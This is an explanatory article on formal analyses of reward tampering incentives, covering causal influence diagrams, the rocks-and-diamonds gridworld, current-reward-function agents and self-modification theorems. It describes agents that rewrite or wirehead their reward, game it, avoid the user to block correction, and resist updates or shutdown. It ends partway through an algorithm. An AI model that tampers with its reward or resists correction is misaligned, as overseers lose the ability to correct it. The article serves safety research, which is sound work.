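# Current-reward-function agents and the formal analysis of reward tampering incentives

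## Reward, tampering and how a causal diagram reveals an incentive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act so as to receive as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the agent gets at each moment. The mechanism that produces it might be a line of code that reads off a game score or a model that has learned from people's ratings. An agent that can reach this mechanism can raise its reward either by doing the task or by interfering with the mechanism. Researchers call this interference reward tampering.

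One proposed remedy for reward tampering is a current-reward-function agent. It predicts the results of different courses of action and scores them with the reward function it has when it chooses, so changing the function later would not improve the score. Designs that differ only in how the agent predicts its own future choices can have quite different incentives. Researchers track these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, rewards and the things that connect them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), working at DeepMind and the Australian National University, give the most thorough treatment of tampering in these terms. They looked for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes, which is a more demanding aim than building a barrier that today's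 agents are too weak to get through.

### The loop that produces reward

Most of the theory models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state Sₜ₊₁, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state a reward Rₜ. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. A standard reinforcement learning agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, R₁ + … + Rₘ, over an episode of m steps. It need not know T or the reward function beforehand, since it can learn about both from the states and rewards that follow its actions.

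The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can freely choose its actions. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions are not very restrictive, because time steps can be arbitrarily short and the state can be as rich as the application needs. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state could be the positions of dirt and obstacles in the house, and for an agent acting in the wider world, it could be the state of the entire universe. However, they question the assumption that a designer can assign a reward to each state so that collecting the largest total amounts to doing the task.

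One reason for doubt, given in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), is that the textbook model treats the reward function as unchanging. In reality, some physical system computes it, and that system is part of the world the agent acts on. The problem is clearest when an agent learns during deployment, where the rewards arise. Everitt and colleagues analyse this case. They expect many of their results to carry over to agents that learn from data gathered earlier, but leave the details to later work.

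### Three kinds of reward

If the reward function can change, "the reward" of a state is ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues therefore write the reward of a state S as R(S; Θ), where R is a fixed form, like a score sheet with blanks, and the parameter Θ supplies the numbers that fill them. Changing Θ changes the reward function.

The *implemented reward function* is the program or model that computes the agent's reward at a given time, and its parameter at step t is Θₜ. The *intended reward function*, with parameter Θ⋆, would score behaviour as the designer or user wants. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives, Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The agent does not receive the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ⋆), which nobody can compute in most applications.

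Observed reward can be compared with intended reward in a test environment, because the designers of the test decide what counts as good behaviour. DeepMind (2017) built nine small worlds in which the agent maximises a reward function, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. According to the notes to the released code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the performance function exists outside the laboratory only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and neither the designer nor the agent has access to it. The comparison is therefore a tool for analysis, and an agent in the field cannot use it.

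### Tampering, and how it differs from gaming

Designers seldom expect the implemented reward function to be right from the start, but they expect it to become right, or right enough, if certain conditions hold. Everitt and colleagues call these the *intended-RF conditions* (RF stands for reward function). They typically require that the agent not modify the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. In the formal model, the conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs, so taking certain actions in certain states breaches them.

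*Reward function tampering* can then be defined exactly as the agent influencing the implemented reward function by causing some intended-RF condition to fail. The definition covers feedback as well as code, so an agent that manipulates its human raters is tampering, just like one that edits a file. It also covers omissions. If the designer relies on the agent to come by for a correction, an agent that avoids the correction has tampered, even though the function has not changed.

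In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets the player execute arbitrary code by performing a particular sequence of moves, and a hypothetical capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that turned on the current. The rats pressed it to the point of forgetting to eat and sleep. Writers on AI often use the word "wireheading" for anything of this kind. An agent could also tamper with its feedback. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always returns the maximum reward.

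*Input tampering* improperly changes the information the reward function receives about the world, without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The extreme version is the "delusion box", a device that gives the agent complete control over the input to its reward function.

Gaming differs from tampering in that the agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up, it games the function by tipping out its bag and vacuuming up the same dirt again. Rewriting the program so that every second earns a thousand points would be reward function tampering, and rigging the scale that weighs the dirt would be input tampering. A better-written reward function would stop the robot from gaining points by emptying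 its bag, but it wouldn't prevent the robot from rewriting the program. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, treat gaming and tampering as two types of reward hacking. Input tampering is harder to separate from gaming, because feeding false data to a sound function also exploits its weakness. The 2021 paper accordingly classes input tampering as a variety of gaming, although it earlier sets gaming aside as a separate matter.

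All of these definitions depend on the designer's view of the situation. The mathematics of a Markov decision process does not mark any part of the world as the reward function. One could fold Θₜ into the state and get an ordinary decision process, in which editing the reward program is one more way to reach a high-scoring state. Everitt and colleagues hold that one cannot identify reward function tampering in a standard decision process, because it depends on the intended-RF conditions and on which part of the environment one interprets as the implemented function. Where a designer has left those conditions vague, the line between tampering and legitimate influence will also be vague.

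### Reading a causal influence diagram

Causal influence diagrams help determine, without simulating an agent, whether its design gives it an incentive to tamper with its reward. They combine the influence diagrams of decision analysis, which date from the 1980s, with the causal graphs associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A diagram of this kind has three types of node. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent utilities, and circles, or chance nodes, represent anything else that can vary. The agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at its tail can causally affect the variable at its head. A dotted arrow into a square is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the variable at the tail when it makes that decision. The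 policy can depend only on variables with such links. The arrows never form a loop.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a program that recommends a calorie intake (the square in the diagram) to improve a user's fitness (the diamond). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot measure, so it has to rely on the step count from a fitness tracker. Solid arrows run from physical activity to fitness and to the step count, and from calorie intake to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to calorie intake.

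They also distinguish the graph from the model. The graph fixes only which variables may affect which. A model specifies, for every node except decisions, a probability distribution over its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the distribution for each decision when it adopts a policy. Many models can share one graph, which limits what anyone can conclude from the graph alone.

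In the 2021 paper, an *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can bring about and that raises its observed reward. If the agent can affect a variable X, the graph has a directed path (a chain of arrows) from one of the agent's decisions to X. If X can affect the reward, the graph has a directed path from X to a utility node representing reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

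*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to a recommender system that chooses which posts to show a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The influenced opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to reward, and shifting them may be an instrumental goal, for instance because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts, so the system cannot have the goal of changing them, even if that would help. Rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences removes the incentive to shift opinions, because the influenced opinions no longer lead to any reward. This holds as long as the model predicts what the original user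 would have clicked and has not absorbed the effect of earlier posts.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that the path rule is the best test possible from the graph alone. They define an instrumental control incentive on X as present when changing the decision only through its effect on X, with its other effects held fixed, would change the expected reward. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, no model with that graph contains such an incentive. If there is such a path, at least one model with that graph does. The proof covers only diagrams with a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can be treated as a single decision.

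"At least one model" is a weak guarantee, because a different model may describe the actual system. An arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X without requiring it. The probability distribution for Y may be the same whatever the value of X, as it would be if this user clicked on the same things whatever his opinions. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one is present. Proving that requires the model's numerical values or observation of a real agent.

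The asymmetry suits a designer who wants assurance, because the designer wants to show that an incentive is absent. But if the designer has left out an arrow that exists in the world, the proof does not apply to the real world. Everitt, Carey and colleagues grant that the causal relationships must be known beforehand, but answer that many of them follow directly from how one builds the agent and its objective. They add that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives and struggles with causal relationships that change over time. The method also covers only what the agent does as a means to reward, so a missing path does not rule out the agent damaging its reward function by accident while pursuing something else.

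Another rule covers variables that the agent only observes. If every path from a variable O to a reward passes through at least one of the agent's own actions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for O is to make it more informative about something else. In the fitness example, suppose the program can remind the user to wear the tracker before it makes a recommendation. The step count affects fitness only through that recommendation, so the reminder is useful if it makes the count a better guide to physical activity. Faking a high count would only lead the program to a recommendation that is worse by its own standard. This information rule assumes that the earlier and later decisions serve the same objective, which may not hold if the reward function can change between them.

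Such diagrams describe an agent that "knows" its situation and optimises accordingly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* acknowledges that the agent may receive no reward signal after training, and that its utility is then a useful fiction as long as it predicts what the system does. Whether today's trained systems pursue reward is an empirical question, separate from which actions would increase their reward if they did.

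### The diagram of a reward function that can change

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to what they call a Markov decision process with a modifiable implemented reward function. They draw it for three time steps, enough to show its structure. As in an ordinary Markov decision process, the states S₁, S₂ and S₃ follow one another, the agent's actions A₁ and A₂ affect the next state, and each state has an arrow to its reward. They add a second row of circles, Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃, for the implemented reward function at each step, each with an arrow to that step's reward. The next function depends on the current function, state and action, and on the intended function Θ⋆. The dependence on Θ⋆ represents the user's corrections, and the dependence on state and action represents how the agent can influence the function or those corrections.

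Now one can trace the ways in which the agent's first action reaches a reward:

| Path | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | The agent changes the world, and the changed world scores better |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ | The same, with the benefit a step later |
| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | The agent changes the reward function, and the changed function gives a better score |
| A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ | The same, with the changed function still in force a step later |

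The user benefits from the state of the world and rarely from the reward function itself, so the designer hopes the agent will obtain reward through S. But the graph also contains paths to reward through Θ. By the path rule, influencing the reward function may therefore be an instrumental goal of the standard agent, and the graph alone cannot rule this out. Determining whether the goal actually arises requires a model with numerical values.

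### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' model is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from the adjacent cell. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks.

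Two further cells hold the parameters of the implemented reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the observed reward at step t is

Rₜ = Θ(diamond, t) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock, t) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent steps on its cell. When the agent visits the user's cell, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Both parameters start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter cells. An agent that satisfies them reaches the user's cell early on and has the intended reward function from then on.

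For simplicity, we assume the goal area has room for all three objects and compare three possible futures by their reward per step once everything is in place.

| Future | Parameters in force (rock, diamond) | Observed reward | Score by the initial function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, collect all three objects | +1, +1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
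| B: avoid the user, leave the parameters alone, collect the two rocks | +1, −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C: visit the user, collect the diamond | −1, +1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A ranks highest by observed reward, B by the function the agent began with, and C by the intended function.

The standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which evaluates each state with the reward function in force at that time. The column of observed rewards gives these values, so the agent picks A. It needs only one detour, to the diamond's parameter cell, because the rock parameter already has the value the agent needs. The reward of 3 is the maximum possible with three objects and parameters of at most +1.

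The length of the episode matters somewhat. Suppose that future A takes a steps to set up and future B takes b steps. Ignoring the reward earned during setup, A yields 3(m − a) over m steps and B yields 2(m − b), so A yields more when m is greater than 3a − 2b. If setup took 20 steps for A and 12 for B, the break-even point would come at 36 steps. In an episode of 100 steps, tampering would earn 240 against 176. Tampering might not be worthwhile for a very short-lived agent, but A's advantage grows with every step past the break-even point.

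Future B is also tampering by the definition, although it resembles good behaviour. The agent leaves its parameters alone and does what its reward function rewards, but it walks around the user to keep that function from being corrected, which breaks an intended-RF condition. B is the worst of the three futures by the intended function, below even A, where the diamond at least ends up in the goal area. If the parameter cells were removed from the board, so that the agent could no longer edit anything, the standard agent would still prefer B to C, by 2 to 1, and stay away from the user.

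Future C also changes the reward function. The agent visits the user, the parameters flip, and the diamond, which would have cost a point, now earns one. On the diagram, this influence runs along the same kind of path through Θ as the sabotage in A. The diagram does not mark which changes are corrections that the designer welcomes. The designer's list of intended-RF conditions separates C from A.

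The table makes it easier to interpret Claim 1 of Everitt and colleagues, that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The diagram alone shows only that such a goal is possible, and the gridworld gives one set of numbers for which the agent has it.

They note an exception when the implemented function already gives the maximal reward in every state. No change to it could add anything, so the agent lacks the goal of changing it. An agent that receives 3 whatever happens on the board, for example, has no use for the parameter cells. But the exception seems to assume that the function would otherwise stay as it is. If a user were ready to replace the constant 3 with something sensible, the agent would lose reward and would again have a reason to avoid the user. A constant maximal reward is also useless for teaching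 a task, so designers cannot use the exception to remove the tampering incentive.

A correct initial reward function does not by itself prevent tampering if the agent can change it to a more generous one. The version of the gridworld in DeepMind's released code has no user cell, and its parameters start at the correct values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Its main level contains one diamond, three rocks and a goal area of four cells. An agent that does not tamper can earn 1 per step. An agent that flips the rock parameter and brings all four objects to the goal area earns 4 per step, while its true performance falls to −2.

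In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues report a small experiment on an earlier variant of the board. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are written as words that the player can push around. The rocks outnumber the diamonds, so the strategy that earns the most reward is to push the word that determines the reward and then gather rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered this. It collected more reward than the alternative design they tested, but did much worse at gathering diamonds. The world is so small that random exploration will eventually lead an agent to the decisive word. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn to tamper from the step-by-step reward signal alone, with no prior notion of what a reward function is. They write that in most environments of the time, tampering was beyond what reinforcement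 learning agents could do.

The obvious defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward function so that the agent cannot tamper with it. In the diagram, this is an attempt to delete the arrow from the agent's actions to Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such measures to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The designer can more easily control the other end of the path, by deciding what the agent maximises. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was working on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, proposed letting the agent evaluate its simulated futures with its current reward function. In the table, this means choosing by the column for the initial function.

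## An agent that protects its current reward function

At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent compares possible futures by the reward it expects to receive from then on:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-reward-function agent compares the same futures by

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Here the agent scores every future state with the reward function it has when it chooses, including states it will reach after the function has changed. Θₖ comes before the action Aₖ, so nothing the agent does at time k can alter it. Installing a function that gives higher rewards at later steps therefore no longer directly increases the sum.

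A later reward function can still matter indirectly. At the next step the agent maximises reward under Θₖ₊₁, so its later choices may undo its earlier ones. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board spends several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then pushes them out again to make room for diamonds after its reward function changes. This behaviour is *time-inconsistent*, so a designer also has to decide what the agent assumes about its own later choices. A *TI-considering* agent (TI is short for time inconsistency) predicts that it will act differently if its reward function changes. The alternative is to plan as if every later action will serve the present function, which leads to quite different incentives.

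### The argument for guarding a goal

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite its own code. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible proofs. The searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewrite now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. If it finds one, the program runs the rewrite. The program can even rewrite its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

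A rewrite might also install an unreliable proof searcher, which would then approve harmful changes. Schmidhuber addresses this by requiring the proof to establish the value of the first rewrite together with all the later rewrites it makes possible. The Gödel machine thus uses its present utility function to evaluate the future, including how its altered self would behave.

How much protection this gives depends on what the utility function measures. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine receives during its lifetime. A machine with this utility function has no reason to change the formula, but it gains from any increase in the inputs, whatever the cause. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best course is to repeat forever an action that stimulates a pleasure centre. In these environments, the machine may delete most of its software,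 including the proof searcher. The current-reward-function agent avoids this outcome only because its function R(S; Θ) scores states of the world rather than the reward input.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the argument to almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system. He argued that such a system will tend to protect its utility function from modification unless its designers explicitly counteract this and other "drives". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a short version on his website Self-Aware Systems, uses chess as an example. A system that wants to play chess well should resist having that aim replaced, because it would then spend less time on chess. An earlier post on the site, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), gives some exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military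 system would prefer a modification that preserved some of its goals to complete destruction. In these cases the system still decides by its present goal, which is better served by accepting the change.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. He had designed utility functions that gave an agent no reason to falsify its own observations, and he needed to check that the agent would not replace such a function with a laxer one. In his model, a policy maps each history of actions and observations to an action and the agent's next policy. A policy's value is the utility of the current history plus the discounted value of what follows, including the effects of any policies the agent later adopts. The agent's policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value.

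According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, π* always picks itself as successor. If some other policy π′ were strictly better, then after at least one possible observation it would have to choose a better combination of action and successor than π* would. But π* by definition chooses the best combination in every situation, so no such π′ exists. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard found the last condition reasonable, since an agent has no reason to spend effort modifying itself if it gains nothing.

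### Three ways to value self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) investigated when the argument for goal preservation fails. Each action in their model combines a *world action*, which affects the environment, with a choice of the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor γ < 1 for each further step into the future. The agent can make any modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates the abilities of any real system, because if even such an agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to modify itself should too.

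They compare three value functions, which are rules for working out how good an action is. Where uₜ is the present utility function and uₜ₊₁ the one that the action installs, the rules are:

- *Hedonistic*: the utility of the next history according to uₜ₊₁, plus γ times the value of continuing with the present policy.
- *Ignorant*: the utility of the next history according to uₜ, plus γ times the value of continuing with the present policy.
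- *Realistic*: the utility of the next history according to uₜ, plus γ times the value of continuing with the policy that the action installs.

| Value function | Function that scores the future | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Seeks it | The agent cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The present one | Indifferent | The agent damages itself |
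| Realistic | The present one | Avoids harmful changes | The agent resists modification by others |

Their example of a chess program illustrates the differences. The program plays through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Sending this command is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Utility is at most 1 at each step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a policy that installs the constant function reaches this maximum. With γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10, and the agent gets it without winning any games. It then has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about staying in operation and preventing anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop. Standard reinforcement learning agents are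 hedonistic because they count whatever reward they receive.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its chess goal, but assumes that its present policy will choose all its future moves. It therefore gives the same value to two policies that make the same moves and differ only in what they do to the agent's own code. For example, it is indifferent between making a good move and making the same move while deleting its chess goal. It has no incentive to delete the goal or to preserve it, and it might damage its own circuitry for the same reason. Despite its name, the agent could know that self-modification is possible, and even have an accurate model of its own code, and still use this value function.

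A realistic agent works out that the altered program would play bad chess, because the program would receive full utility for any move. This is a loss by the agent's current goal, so it does not send the command. The general theorem is that if an agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof goes step by step. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some possible observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting the policy would lower its expected utility. It can avoid this loss by keeping a policy that continues to act optimally, so an optimal agent does not adopt the worse one.

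Hibbard's result is weaker because it shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself. Others may be just as good by the agent's calculation and terrible by the original goal. The ignorant agent has this problem. It rates every modification as equal to no modification, so Hibbard's rule of changing only for a strict improvement would stop it from ever modifying itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement therefore also holds for ignorant agents. Without the rule, the same agent could erase its goal and expect to lose nothing. So the existence of one safe optimal policy does not distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties, so it rules out this failure.

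The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself, for instance to make its code run faster, as long as the new policy does equally well by the original function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues preferred the realistic value function to a utility function that punishes self-modification because some changes are useful, and it may be hard to write a penalty that allows those and forbids all others.

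The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach through its own choices. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which a learning system would have to find out. It applies only to the utility function, not to the function's inputs, so the realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### One decision-maker per time step

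In the 2016 model, only the agent changes its utility function, whereas the Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function also has a user who corrects it. For this setting, Everitt and colleagues describe the realistic agent as TI-considering and diagram it as a game with one player for each time step. Decision-maker 1 chooses A₁ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₁, and decision-maker 2 chooses A₂ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₂. They are the same machine at different moments, but the diagram shows them as separate agents because their objectives may differ. The state S₃ therefore has arrows to two rewards, R(S₃; Θ₁) for decision-maker 1 and R(S₃; Θ₂) for decision-maker 2.

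Each decision-maker must predict what the later ones will do. The algorithm for this is *backwards induction*, which starts at the last decision and works towards the present. For every possible state and every possible reward parameter at that step, it finds the action that the last decision-maker would choose. It then moves one step back. For each state s, parameter θ and action a, it calculates

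Q(s, θ, a) = the expected value of R(Sₖ₊₁; θ) + … + R(Sₘ; θ),

given that all later actions follow the choices already worked out. The best action at step k is the one with the highest Q. The parameter θ stays the same throughout the sum, while each later action responds to whatever parameter is in force when its turn comes.

Suppose the board is so small that the agent makes only two decisions. It first either walks past the user or goes around, and then pushes either a rock or a diamond into the goal area. Walking past the user changes the reward parameters from +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Backwards induction starts with the push. Decision-maker 2 would push the rock under the initial parameters and the diamond under the corrected ones. For decision-maker 1, walking past the user therefore leads to a diamond in the goal area, worth −1 under Θ₁,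 and going around leads to a rock, worth +1. It goes around, and would do so even if the detour carried a penalty of less than 2 points.

On the diagram, this incentive runs along the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁).

The agent's first action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action and, through that, the world. The first reward function then scores the result. The shorter path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ gave the standard agent a reason to tamper, but for this agent it does not lead to any reward that counts for decision-maker 1.

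An agent can have the incentive without running this calculation explicitly. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a common learning algorithm, may naturally be TI-considering. SARSA estimates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect how a changed reward function affects later behaviour.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

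Decision-maker 1 can influence A₂ in its favour by keeping the reward function unchanged. But an agent might have other uses for its reward function, some of which could lead it to change the function. Everitt and colleagues therefore make three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The diagram therefore has no arrow from any Θ to any state. This excludes an incentive to change the function to get something from the environment. The assumption fails if others can read the function and respond to it. For example, a trader might inspect the agent's code and hand over goods only to agents whose reward function makes them pay afterwards. An agent whose function gives no weight to paying might do better, by that same function, to install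 one that does, because it would gain the goods in exchange for the payment. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the agent changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Hibbard's condition that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program plays a similar role to the privacy assumption.

The analysis also assumes that the reward function is *uninformative*, meaning that once the current state and action are known, knowing the past and present reward functions does not help predict the next state. In the diagram, no arrow runs from the intended function Θ⋆ to any state. Without this assumption, an agent might change its reward function to learn from what happens next. Suppose the user on the board sometimes clears unwanted objects out of the goal area by hand. An agent that earns points for rocks would benefit from knowing whether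 the user dislikes them. It could flip a parameter of its reward function and watch how the user corrects it, since the correction reveals the user's preferences and so what the user is likely to remove. If the agent is also uncertain about how the world works, the facts it is uncertain about and the reward function must not influence each other or have a common cause in the diagram.

The third assumption is that reward functions are *state-based*. The score that the agent's present function gives a future moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on the reward function the agent will have by then. This excludes a direct preference for having one function over another. A designer could break the assumption by giving a robot a point every time someone updates its reward function, hoping to make it cooperative. The robot could then gain by causing unnecessary updates.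 In an extreme case, the present function might score each future moment by whatever reward the agent will then receive. That would restore the standard agent's objective and its incentive to install a function that gives higher rewards.

Under these assumptions, decision-maker 1 can benefit from Θ₂ only through its effect on the agent's later actions. Θ₂ is private, so it cannot affect the states directly. It cannot directly affect decision-maker 1's rewards either, because those are state-based and use Θ₁. It does affect decision-maker 2's rewards, but those do not count for decision-maker 1. It can also influence Θ₃, but the same reasoning applies to Θ₃.

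Decision-maker 1 would like later actions to be the best ones according to Θ₁. If Θ₂ is the same as Θ₁, decision-maker 2 will choose those actions. Since the reward function is uninformative, no other Θ₂ could lead to better actions by supplying useful knowledge. Preserving the function is therefore an optimal way to influence later actions. This gives Claim 2 of Everitt and colleagues, which states that when the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for it is to preserve it.

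"Preserve" here means that every action that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the earlier one. Doubling both parameters, from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, leaves the optimal actions unchanged, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, an agent that earns a point for each rock and nothing for diamonds would have no reason to prevent a new function from also rewarding diamonds, provided that fetching them never delayed collecting a rock. The agent has an incentive to prevent only changes that would make its later behaviour worse by the standard of its current reward function.

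Claim 2 covers only the reward function, but an agent can also limit what its successors can do by changing the state of the world. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent can push objects but not pull them, so it cannot get a rock out of a corner. If a rock-collecting agent could not avoid the user, it might first push the rocks into corners of the goal area, where they would stay even after the user corrected its reward function.

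### Protection and resistance to correction

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the TI-considering agent chooses future B, in which it avoids the user and collects the two rocks, because B scores highest by its initial reward function. The standard agent chooses future A, which also brings in the diamond and loses a point for it by the initial function. Over the 100-step episode considered earlier, scoring by the initial function reduces A's value from 240 to 80, compared with 176 for B.

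With the changed objective, the agent no longer gains from rewriting its reward function to be more generous, but it still tampers by avoiding the user. It ends up in the future that is worst according to the intended reward function. Its current reward function was wrong from the start, and the agent avoids the visit that was the designer's only way to correct it. In a richer environment, an agent with the same incentive might prevent the correction by influencing the user.

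The same agent does well if its reward function is right from the start. In DeepMind's released version of the board, which starts with the correct parameters, the agent has no reason to flip the rock parameter and collect everything. Its current function gives that outcome −2 per step, so it collects only the diamond, for 1 per step. If the shortest route to the diamond crossed the rock parameter's cell, the agent would go around it, because crossing would make its later selves collect rocks. The detour would lose a few points, but the wrong function would lose 3 points per step for the rest of the episode.

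Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Protection is useful where the function is reliable and the threat comes from accidents or outsiders. A TI-considering agent that receives its updates by radio would have a reason to block a forged update from an intruder. It would have the same reason to block a genuine update from the manufacturer that changed its behaviour by the same amount, because it considers only how its later actions would score under its current reward function, not who makes the change or whether they have a right to.

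The agent also stops protecting its original reward function once that function changes. Suppose the agent accidentally moves onto the rock parameter's cell in DeepMind's version. At the next step its function rewards rocks, and flipping the parameter back would reduce its expected reward from 4 per step to 1. It would then protect the damaged function as carefully as it protected the correct one. It would do the same for a change made by an attacker. A user likewise needs to get only one complete correction through, after which the agent will protect the intended function. A partial correction is riskier because the agent will resist the rest of it.

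Omohundro's exceptions suggest that the user can sometimes force the agent to accept a correction by threatening to switch it off. On the board, the threat would not work for the full correction. If the user switches the agent off while the goal area is empty, the initial function gives 0 per step, while visiting the user leads to −1, so the agent does better by being switched off. Under the same threat, the agent would accept a change that set both parameters to +1. It would then collect all three objects, and because two of them are the rocks that its initial function rewards, it would score 1 by that function. The threat works only to the extent that the new goal overlaps with the old one, so it is least effective where the initial function was most wrong.

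Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already listed this kind of resistance among the problems of realistic agents. An agent that is open to correction is called *corrigible*, and a realistic agent is not corrigible when a correction would make its behaviour worse by its present function. They also noted that the problem affects agents that are supposed to learn their goals over time. If learning changes the agent's initial utility function, the agent evaluates each change as a loss, and it gains by turning itself into an agent that does not learn. A realistic agent may also remove exploration from its own code. Exploration means trying actions that seem second-best so that the agent does not get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world, but it usually lowers expected utility by the agent's present beliefs.

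## An agent that plans as if its reward function will not change

A TI-ignoring agent scores the future with its current reward function, as a TI-considering agent does. Unlike a TI-considering agent, it plans as if it will never observe a new reward function and will choose every later action by the current one. This assumption is false whenever someone changes the function, but it is useful because an agent that expects to keep pursuing its current goal whatever happens has no reason to defend that goal.

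### The algorithm and the missing path

Everitt and colleagues give this agent a short algorithm. At step k, with the world in state s and the reward parameter at θ, the agent does the following:

1. For every possible policy π, it predicts the states Sₖ₊₁, …, Sₘ that would follow if π chose all the remaining actions.
2. It gives π the value V(π), which is the expected value of R(Sₖ₊₁; θ) + … + R(Sₘ; θ).
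3. It takes the action that the best policy recommends in s.

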